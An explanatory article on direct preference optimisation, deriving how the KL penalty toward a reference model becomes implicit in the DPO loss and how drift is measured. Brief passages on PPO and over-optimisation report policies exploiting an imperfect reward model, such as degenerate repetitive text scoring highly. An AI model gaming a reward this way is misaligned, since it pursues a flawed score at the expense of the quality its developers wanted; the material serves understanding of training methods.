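# Implicit KL regularisation in direct preference optimisation, and how drift from the reference model is checked

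## DPO, the reference model and KL divergence

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to fit chat models to human preferences. Both methods start from the same objective, which is the reward for good responses minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. The penalty is proportional to a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

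RLHF training code computes the KL divergence between the model and its reference, or an estimate of it, throughout the run. The DPO loss contains no KL term and a standard DPO run never computes the divergence, so a developer who wants to know how far the model has drifted has to measure it separately.

### Language models as distributions over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole response:

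π(y|x) = π(y_1|s_1) × π(y_2|s_2) × … × π(y_T|s_T)

Here T is the number of tokens in the response and s_t is the prompt plus the first t−1 tokens. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses. There are far too many responses to write this distribution out, but sampling a response or finding the log-probability of a given one takes little compute.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it as π_θ, where θ stands for its weights. The reference model, π_ref, is usually produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train a model pretrained on a large body of text to imitate examples of good responses. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so their output distributions are identical at the first training step.

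### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. To get from such labels to a numerical reward, RLHF relies on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons that also serves to rate players in tournaments. It assumes that each response has a score r(x, y), and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

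P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% probability. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so preference data can determine the differences between rewards on a prompt but not their absolute level.

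In RLHF, a separate network called the reward model scores the outputs. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a language model already trained to summarise Reddit posts. They added a layer that outputs a single number, r, and trained the network to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over human comparisons of summaries. They released about 64,000 comparisons, which cover only a tiny fraction of the possible summaries.

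### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions P and Q over responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) × [log P(y) − log Q(y)]

with the sum running over all responses. Put differently, it is the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over responses drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, notes that practitioners speak of "KL distance", although KL does not satisfy the formal definition of a distance. One reason is that swapping P and Q changes the answer.

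Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and two policies are each compared with the same reference model. One, the narrowed policy, has almost stopped producing B. The other, the shifted policy, has started producing C, which the reference model hardly ever produces.

| | Reference | Narrowed policy | Shifted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
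| Probability of B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Probability of C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Reverse KL, policy first (nats) | | 0.62 | 1.61 |
| Forward KL, reference first (nats) | | 1.57 | 0.64 |

Reverse KL, KL(π_θ || π_ref), is an average over the policy's own responses. For the shifted policy, it is 0.25 × log(0.25/0.50) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.49) + 0.50 × log(0.50/0.01) = −0.173 − 0.168 + 1.956, or about 1.61 nats. Response C contributes the largest term and the only positive one. Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π_θ), is an average over the reference model's responses. Response C contributes little to it because the reference model produces C only 1% of the time.

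For the narrowed policy, forward KL is instead the larger of the two, and it is large. The policy's samples almost never include B, so losing B adds almost nothing to reverse KL. Reverse KL is therefore sensitive to text that the reference would not have written, but much less sensitive to text that the policy has stopped producing. If a policy assigned zero probability to outputs that make up half of the reference's probability mass and kept the rest in their old proportions, its reverse KL would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while its forward KL would be infinite.

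The probability of a response is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens, so the log-ratio of a response, log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x), is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging that sum over responses sampled from the policy gives the reverse KL for whole responses.

One can go a step further. Hold the text so far, s_t, fixed and let the policy draw the next token. The average log-ratio of that token is, by definition, the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Hence:

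KL(π_θ || π_ref) = average, over y sampled from π_θ, of Σ_t KL(π_θ(·|s_t) || π_ref(·|s_t))

The identity holds only when the policy generated the text. Summing per-token divergences over responses from another source, such as a fixed dataset, does not give the reverse KL. The sum also grows with length, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without the response length. At 0.02 nats per token, the sum is 1 nat over 50 tokens and 10 nats over 500.

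### Why RLHF penalises KL

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(π_θ || π_ref)

where the averages run over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. At β = 0.1, a policy that has moved 10 nats from the reference must have gained at least one unit of reward to be worth the move.

The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model is an estimate that is reliable only for text resembling its training data. Stiennon and colleagues tested how far policies can be optimised against such an estimate by training them with a range of β values, using an earlier version of their reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with summaries written by Reddit users. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with heavier optimisation labellers preferred them less often than the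 reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give a cruder demonstration in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to pretrained language models. In one test, they removed the KL penalty and rewarded a small model for continuing stories with positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier. The model produced strings of repeated cheerful words, and two samples for the same prompt were identical. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness made the samples differ, but they were still gibberish.

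Rafailov and colleagues give the KL penalty two purposes: to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, and to preserve diversity so that the policy does not collapse onto a few high-reward answers. A bonus for randomness can help only with the second. The KL penalty serves both, though it seems to protect diversity only weakly, since it rose so little when the narrowed policy dropped response B. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style.

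*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) weakens, or at least changes, the case for the penalty. It used a second, "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and varied β. The gold score depended only on how much KL a policy had accumulated. A larger β made the score level off earlier, much as early stopping would, but did not improve the score at any given KL. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If the result holds more widely, quality depends on distance from the reference, whatever mechanism limits it, and knowing that distance is useful even in a run without a penalty.

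### How PPO measures and controls KL

Most of the early RLHF work used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The code then computes the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference, and subtracts the scaled difference from the score:

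R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × [log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

PPO updates the weights to make responses with a high R more likely. Because the responses are sampled from the policy, the average of the subtracted term is β times the reverse KL, as the objective requires. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes token-level code in which each token gets its own share of the penalty and the last token also gets the reward model's score. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) calls including the penalty in the reward the standard implementation, but some current code puts it directly in the loss.

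PPO's update rule also limits how far the policy moves from its own recent version, which is easy to confuse with regularisation towards the reference model. This limit slows drift from the reference but doesn't bound it, because many small updates can add up to a large change.

Measuring the KL during PPO takes little extra compute, because PPO already generates samples and only the reference model has to be run over them. Averaging the log-ratios over a batch gives an estimate of the KL (lower-variance estimators exist), and plotting it at each step gives a curve. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, Lambert says that practitioners watch this curve and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. Some also use the KL to filter runs. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) reports discarding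 every run that finished with a KL above 20, because in the researchers' experience larger values went together with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

Fixing β does not fix the KL, however. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. So for some experiments they chose a target KL and let a controller adjust β during training:

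e_t = (KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, clipped to lie between −0.2 and 0.2

β_(t+1) = β_t × (1 + 0.1 × e_t)

If the target is 10 nats and the current estimate is 15, the relative error is 0.5, which the clip cuts to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. The higher β penalises drift slightly more heavily, and the controller keeps raising it until the KL comes back down to the target. If the KL falls below the target, β shrinks. No single update can change β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes about 35 updates, and one noisy batch cannot change the penalty much. The targets were 10 nats for positive sentiment and 6 nats for vivid description, on continuations of 24 tokens. That is roughly 0.4 and 0.25 nats per token, a good deal of drift for such short texts.

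Developers have since moved away from such controllers and, according to Lambert, now mostly use a small constant β. He adds that many recipes for reasoning models, which replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer, have no KL penalty, partly because such checks are much harder to over-optimise than a reward model. In one public training run that he shows, β is set to zero but the KL divergence from the reference model is still logged.

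### Training on fixed pairs

DPO trains without sampling from the policy. Rafailov and colleagues wrote the reward in terms of the policy itself, which let them replace the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop with a single classification loss on a fixed set of preference pairs. For each pair, the code computes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy and under the reference, and uses those four numbers to adjust the policy's weights. The coefficient β remains as a scale factor inside the loss, but no KL estimate enters the loss. Because there are no samples over which to average a log-ratio, the KL curve that a PPO user would watch has to be computed separately. DPO is a common component of open-model recipes in 2026. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2, all released in 2025, among the models whose developers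 used it or a close variant. He thinks it leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results.

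## How the KL penalty disappears into the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss from the RLHF objective in a few lines of algebra. The RLHF objective includes the KL penalty as an explicit term. Only the factor β and the reference model's log-probabilities for two stored responses remain from that term in the DPO loss.

### The policy that maximises the objective

For one prompt x, the RLHF objective is

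J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) × [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

The log-ratio term, averaged over π, is the KL penalty. Now suppose that π can be any probability distribution over responses, which ignores the limits of a real network. The best policy then has a closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Z(x), the partition function, is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why π* is optimal, solve the formula for r and put the result back into J. The reference probabilities cancel and leave

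J(π) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π || π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy. This result is older than RLHF for language models. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits it to Ziebart and colleagues (2008) and to Grünwald and Dawid (2004).

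The KL penalty and the reward are now combined into a single divergence, measured from π* instead of π_ref. The reference model still matters because π* is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward. A response with zero probability under the reference model therefore has zero probability under π*, however high its reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the reweighted values are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. They sum to Z = 2.793, and dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy.

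| | Reward | Reference | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Probability of B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Probability of C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, so it scores 1.03. The reference policy scores 0.70. A policy that always answered C would get the full reward of 2, but its KL penalty would be log 5 ≈ 1.61, so it would score 0.39, less than the reference.

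### From the optimal policy to a loss on pairs

For a language model, nobody can compute π* this way, because Z is a sum over every possible response. DPO instead reads the formula in reverse and asks which reward would make a given policy optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × log Z(x)

In the example at β = 1, the log-ratios of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding log Z, which is 1.03, recovers the rewards 0, 1 and 2. The KL penalty was an average over the policy's samples, but the reward formula uses β times the log-ratio of a single response. Averaging that term over samples from π* would give back β times the KL.

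The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt. Both contain β × log Z(x), so it cancels:

P(y_1 beats y_2) = σ(β × log(π*(y_1|x) / π_ref(y_1|x)) − β × log(π*(y_2|x) / π_ref(y_2|x)))

For C against B this is σ(0.97 + 0.03) = σ(1), or 73%, as the original rewards imply. Dropping Z loses no information about preferences, because preferences don't determine a reward's absolute level. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every reward on a prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also show that every family of reward functions that differ only by such constants has exactly one member of the form β × log(π/π_ref), provided that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability.

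It remains to put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* and to fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. Write the margin of a pair as

margin = log(π_θ(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − log(π_θ(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x))

and the DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(β × margin)

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio, in place of the reward model's score. It contains no KL divergence term and no average over the policy's own responses. The reference model contributes two numbers per pair, its log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as the coefficient on the KL penalty in the original objective and as the factor that converts margins into the log-odds of a preference in the DPO loss.

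The last substitution also makes the KL guarantee weaker than it looks. The algebra holds for π*, the optimum for the reward behind people's preferences, whereas π_θ is whatever policy the optimiser has produced so far. Every policy π, including π_θ, is the optimum of some KL-penalised objective, because if the reward is defined as β × log(π/π_ref), then Z is 1 and the optimum is π itself. Being optimal in this sense therefore puts no limit on how far a policy has drifted.

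DPO is guaranteed to have the same KL as the RLHF solution only if its implicit reward matches the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt, on all responses, including those that appear in no preference pair. The common claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF rests on this kind of assumption, according to Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) in *The Importance of Online Data*. They call the assumption unrealistic because supervised learning can at best guarantee accuracy on average over its training distribution.

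### What each update does

The gradient of the loss shows what remains of the reference model during training. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is the average over pairs of

−β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)) × [∇ log π_θ(chosen|x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected|x)]

An optimiser moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor σ(…) sets how hard. At the first step policy and reference are identical, so every margin is zero, every pair has a weight of 0.5 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. At β = 0.1, a pair whose margin has reached 10 nats has a weight of 0.27, and at 50 nats the weight is below 0.01. (The appendix in which Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient has the two responses the wrong way round inside σ. The version in their main text is the correct one.)

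The reference model enters only through this weight. It can weaken the push on a pair, but it never supplies a push of its own towards the reference. An explicit KL penalty does. The gradient of the reverse KL is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of

log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) × ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Minimising the KL penalty lowers the probability of any sampled response that the policy produces more often than the reference model does, whether or not that response appears in the data. Song and colleagues add this term to the DPO loss in hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which requires sampling from the policy throughout training. The weight in plain DPO still matters. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without it can make the model degenerate.

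### β as a price on KL

Averaging the log-ratio of the optimal policy over its own responses gives its distance from the reference:

KL(π* || π_ref) = E[r]/β − log Z

where E[r] is the average reward under π*. In the example this is 1.35 − 1.03 = 0.32 nats at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it is 1.76/0.5 − 2.61 = 0.92.

The formula does not specify a desired distance from the reference model. β sets the penalty per nat of KL, and the distance at the optimum also depends on the rewards. If β stays at 1 in the example but the rewards double to 0, 2 and 4, the optimum is again (0.04, 0.16, 0.80), at 0.92 nats, because only the ratio of reward to β matters. A target KL, like those that the adaptive controllers in PPO aim for, specifies the distance directly. When Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on generating positive film reviews, they had to use both kinds of setting, running PPO with target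 KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats and DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5.

Song and colleagues show that if a reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, the KL penalty keeps the optimal RLHF policy within 2R/β nats of the reference model. This is because the optimal policy must do at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, and its expected reward can exceed the reference's by at most 2R. The bound can be loose. In the example it is 4 nats at β = 1, while the actual divergence is 0.32. It also has no direct counterpart in DPO, where the reward is a multiple of the log-ratio and isn't clipped, whereas developers commonly clip reward model scores.

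In DPO the size of the rewards comes from the labels. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and people prefer one response to another with probability p, the loss on that pair is lowest at

margin = log(p / (1 − p)) / β

At β = 0.1, a preference that 73% of labellers share calls for a margin of 10 nats, and one that 95% share calls for about 29. Two datasets can therefore lead to very different distances at the same β, simply because labellers agreed more in one than in the other. (If they always agree, no finite margin is enough.)

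*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) lets labellers be more or less noisy than the standard Bradley–Terry model assumes. The probability that a labeller prefers response 1 to response 2 becomes P = σ((r_1 − r_2)/s), where r_1 and r_2 are the responses' rewards and s is the noise scale. The β in the DPO loss then equals the KL coefficient divided by s. Preference data cannot separate the two, so a DPO run at β = 0.1 is equally consistent with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and s = 1 or a KL coefficient of 1 and s = 10. β is usually read as the KL coefficient because s is set to 1 by convention.

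β alone does not determine the KL distance from the reference model, though practical guides tend to describe it as if it did. *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, says that β sets the KL distance explicitly because DPO steps towards a fixed solution. This is too strong even for the exact optimum with fixed rewards, and a real run may also stop well short of that optimum. *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation of the DPO code in the open-source library TRL, says that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model, which is the right direction for the exact optimum with fixed rewards.

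The size of the shortfall also depends on β. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, at several values of β with the same learning rate. The KL measured on validation prompts was highest at an intermediate value, β = 0.002, where it reached 0.83 per token, compared with 0.54 at β = 0.01. At the smallest values, the policy barely moved from the reference even though the penalty was weakest. This is because the gradient is multiplied by β, so lowering β shrinks the updates as well as the penalty. Kruzhilov models training as stopping once the gradient with respect to the margin falls below some tolerance τ. In that model, training never starts if β is below 2τ, and the margin reached is largest when β is about 4.6τ.

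The experiment used plain stochastic gradient descent, in which step size is proportional to the gradient. Most DPO runs use AdamW, which rescales gradients and so masks much of the effect until β is very small. Around the common default of β = 0.1, raising β probably still reduces drift. Kruzhilov's models were also small, and he trained only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of the full networks. But the result is enough to show that distance from the reference model can't be inferred from β alone.

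### Why a DPO run does not compute KL

The simplest reason DPO doesn't estimate the KL penalty is that it can train without doing so. PPO needs the estimate at every step to compute its reward, but DPO doesn't compute a penalised reward like this.

The code also can't get reverse KL as a by-product, because evaluating it requires samples from the current policy, as Song and colleagues stress. The preference pairs don't provide these, since they were written before training began, often by another model. Samples drawn during training also go out of date, because the policy will have changed a few hundred updates later. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) consider this need for fresh samples inefficient, so their method in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* replaces the reverse KL penalty with a term that can be computed from stored data.

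Forward KL looks more convenient because the reference model's responses stay usable as the policy changes. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a forward KL penalty for this reason, and generates its dataset once from the reference model. DPO datasets often come from other sources. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used preference pairs from an unknown language model, so they had to make a reference model by fine-tuning another model on the chosen responses.

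Sampling is also slow compared with the scoring that DPO already does. Each new token depends on those before it, so generating a 500-token response takes 500 sequential steps. Scoring a stored response of that length takes a single pass, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. A DPO step consists of these scoring passes and a weight update. Sampling at every step would lose much of the speed and simplicity that make DPO attractive.

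Measuring KL only occasionally takes much less compute. The samples need no human labels or reward model, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) estimates reverse KL from such unlabelled generations. In the film-review experiment, Rafailov and colleagues sampled from each policy every 100 training steps and computed its KL from the reference model. They used this to evaluate the method, not in the DPO updates.

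The reference model does not have to stay in memory during training. Its log-probabilities for the stored responses never change, so a developer can compute them all beforehand and then unload it. The TRL option for this, `precompute_ref_log_probs`, is off by default and does not work with streamed datasets or with the setting that updates the reference during training. Lambert puts the saving at half of peak memory, which seems high for full fine-tuning, where gradients and optimiser state usually take up far more room than a frozen copy of the weights. With the option on, measuring KL during the run requires loading the reference again, because the stored log-probabilities cover only the responses in the dataset, not new ones.

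### Log-ratios are not KL

The log-ratios in the DPO loss are easy to mistake for KL divergence, but a log-ratio gives the KL divergence between policy and reference only when it is averaged over samples from the policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition when it says, of the RLHF objective, that the log-ratio "represents the KL divergence". The survey also says that the reference model integrates the KL constraint implicitly, and *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026) states that DPO "implicitly incorporates the KL regularization" with strength β. These last two statements fairly describe where the loss comes from.

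The three-response example shows how much the average log-ratio depends on which responses are sampled. At β = 1, the optimal policy's log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Their average is 0.32 when weighted by the policy's own probabilities, which is the reverse KL, and −0.33 when weighted by the reference model's probabilities, which is minus the forward KL. A dataset that contained each response equally often would give −0.03, which is neither. KL can't be negative, so a negative average log-ratio on the training pairs is not a KL divergence.

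The margin is even less directly related to the KL. It is the difference between two log-ratios, so any change that the two responses share cancels out. Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying both probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. At the optimum in the example, the margin of C over A is 2 nats and that of C over B is 1, while the KL is 0.32. TRL's `f_divergence_type` setting, which defaults to `reverse_kl`, can also cause confusion. It selects the divergence in the objective from which the loss is derived, and therefore the function that the code applies to the probability ratios of stored responses. It does not make the trainer estimate a divergence.

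The loss value is no better a guide, because it depends on the margin only through β × margin. Halving β and doubling every margin leaves the loss unchanged. Kruzhilov produced such a case on UltraFeedback, another public preference dataset, by pairing β = 0.01 with twice the learning rate used for β = 0.02. The two runs had nearly identical validation losses, but their KL from the reference differed by a factor of about 3. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against a baseline, differed by about 14 percentage points. On HelpSteer3, the same method produced a KL difference of about a factor of 10.

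## What the loss restrains in place of KL

The DPO loss contains no KL term, but close to the reference model it restrains the policy through a penalty on the square of each pair's margin. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, worked out how this penalty relates to KL. They treat DPO as one of a family of methods that minimise the average of f(βρ) over a fixed set of preference pairs, where ρ is the margin and f differs from method to method. For DPO, f(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which equals −log σ(z).

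### What the equivalence theorem covers

They start from a general version of the claim that DPO and RLHF have the same solution. If a reward function minimises the average of f(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) on the dataset, then the policy that maximises this reward minus β times the reverse KL also minimises the average of f(βρ). The proof uses the substitution from the DPO derivation to show that the two minimisations are the same problem. The theorem doesn't assume that the Bradley–Terry model is true.

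This result requires that the loss has a global minimum and that the policy reaches it. It puts no limit on the KL of a policy that stops short of the minimum. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove a similar result for DPO. They explicitly assume that a minimum exists, to exclude data on which the loss keeps falling as some rewards go to infinity. Datasets with a single label per pair can easily be of this kind.

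### A penalty on squared margins

Every margin is zero at the first training step, so a Taylor expansion around zero describes the early part of a run:

log(1 + e^(−βρ)) ≈ log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8

The first term is constant. The second falls as the margin grows, so minimising it raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The third term is the restraint, and it grows with the size of the margin whichever response the labeller picked, because swapping the labels flips the sign of ρ but leaves ρ² unchanged. Averaged over the dataset, the third term is β²/4 times the average of ½ρ², which Tang and colleagues call the μ-weighted squared loss, where μ is the distribution that the responses in the data came from.

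The margin is zero whenever the policy changes the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount, because the shared change cancels out. The penalty can therefore be zero even if the policy doesn't match the reference on every response in the data, which is the condition they describe.

If the expansion were exact, the push and the restraint would balance at a margin of 2/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.1. The table compares the expansion with the true loss. In the table, "push" is the rate at which the loss falls as βρ rises.

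| βρ | Margin at β = 0.1 (nats) | DPO loss | Expansion | Push, DPO | Push, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.318 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.127 | 0.193 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.018 | 0.693 | 0.02 | −0.50 |

The expansion and the DPO loss agree well up to a margin of about 10 nats. At 20 nats the expansion has stopped pushing the margin up, but the DPO loss still pushes at about a quarter of its initial strength. At 40 nats the expansion would pull the margin back hard, whereas the DPO loss still pushes it up slightly. The squared penalty therefore explains why the push weakens early on, but on a pair whose label never varies, the DPO loss never stops pushing the margin up.

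### The same square on the policy's own samples

The reverse KL penalty turns out to have the same squared form. Its gradient is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log-ratio times ∇ log π_θ(y|x). Now draw two responses independently from the policy, write their log-ratios as ℓ_1 and ℓ_2, and differentiate ½ρ² with the samples held fixed:

∇(½ρ²) = (ℓ_1 − ℓ_2) × (∇ log π_θ(y_1|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_2|x))

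Multiplying this out gives four products. The two that mix y_1 with y_2 average to zero, because the samples are independent and ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Each of the other two averages to the gradient of the reverse KL. Hence:

average of ∇(½ρ²) over independent pairs from π_θ = 2 × ∇KL(π_θ || π_ref)

Tang and colleagues give this identity without the 2 because their derivation carries an extra factor of ½ through the differentiation. The error changes the strength of the penalty but not its direction, so their argument still holds. For a single sampled response, though, the constant is 1. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating the squared estimate gives an unbiased estimate of the KL gradient, even though the squared estimate is itself biased. *VarGrad* (2020), a paper on approximate Bayesian inference,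 has an earlier form of the identity that uses the variance of the log-ratio.

DPO and a KL penalty thus restrain the same kind of quantity, but a KL penalty averages it over responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO averages it over responses in the dataset. This difference matters because the identity fails when the samples don't come from the current policy. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the gradient of the squared log-ratio becomes biased even when the samples come from an older version of the policy, though the bias is generally smaller than with two other common KL estimators.

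When the pairs are independent samples from the reference model and the policy has moved only a little, the substitute is a good one. A second-order expansion of KL gives

KL(π_θ || π_ref) ≈ ¼ × average of ρ²

The last section's example had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. For the optimal policy at β = 1, the right-hand side is 0.31 and the true KL is 0.32. At β = 0.5, they are 1.22 and 0.92. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy almost always gives the third response, and they are 30.5 and 1.61. KL can't go any higher in this example, but the margins can grow without limit.

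### A small squared margin with a large KL

That error is fairly harmless, because the squared margin exaggerates the drift. Tang and colleagues constructed a toy case in which the squared margin can instead understate the drift. The "responses" are points on a line, and the reference distribution is a mixture of three Gaussians, bell-shaped peaks centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy is the same mixture shifted left or right by a distance c, its only parameter. The data come from three narrower peaks with randomly chosen centres.

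Both the KL and the squared penalty are zero at c = 0. Tang and colleagues plotted them for c between −1 and 1 and found that the squared penalty had several other minima, some far from zero. Gradient descent on the squared penalty could settle in one of these while the KL stayed high.

For example, suppose half the data lie around 0 and half around 0.8, and we shift the policy right by c = 0.8. Its first two peaks then line up with the reference's second and third. The log-ratio is log(0.3/0.4) = −0.29 around 0 and log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29 around 0.8, so no margin exceeds about 0.58 nats, and the average of ½ρ² is only 0.08. But the policy's third peak is now at 1.6, where the reference has almost no density and the log-ratio is about 32. Since 30% of the policy's samples land there, the reverse KL is about 9.6 nats. Shifting the policy slightly in either direction misaligns the peaks and raises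 the squared penalty, so c = 0.8 is a local minimum.

The example depends on two restrictions: the data have a gap in coverage near 1.6, and the policy can only slide, without changing shape. Azar and colleagues prove that a squared loss of this type has a single minimum if the reference model produces exactly the responses in the data and the policy can be any distribution over them. A neural network is far more flexible than a single sliding parameter, but it cannot represent every distribution. The counterexample therefore shows that the squared penalty can fall without a fall in KL, but not how often this happens in language models.

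### Deterministic preferences and IPO

Another problem is that when all labellers agree on a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling however large the margin gets. If only 75% agree, the loss at β = 0.1 is lowest at a margin of 11 nats.

Azar and colleagues base their criticism of DPO on a case in which everyone prefers the first of two responses. The Bradley–Terry model can fit a preference of 100% only with an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal policy gives the second response a probability of zero, whatever the KL coefficient. They conclude that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more deterministic. The log-odds scale also gives a lot of weight to preferences that are only nearly certain. Raising a response's win probability from 95% to 98% takes about the same increase in reward as raising it from 50% to 73%.

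If the reference gives each of the two responses a probability of 0.5, a policy that always picks the first has a reverse KL of only 0.69 nats, even though the margin is infinite. But β fails to control this distance, since no value of β can keep the policy any closer to the reference. In a language model, the reference may give a chosen response a probability of e^(−100), and a policy that always produced that response would be 100 nats away.

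Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but they can look unanimous in a dataset. If 80% of people prefer one response, a single label shows a preference of 100%, and three independent labels all agree 52% of the time. Azar and colleagues therefore expect the problem to be worse with limited data. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves a version of this for datasets in which each response appears in only one pair. For these datasets, if the policy can set the probability of each response separately, every global minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair, for any β above zero.

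Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a policy that chooses among three responses, starting from equal probabilities. The dataset held one comparison of each pair, in which the first response beat both others and the second beat the third. They trained for 18,000 steps at several values of the coefficient, with ten random seeds for each, and DPO always converged to the first response.

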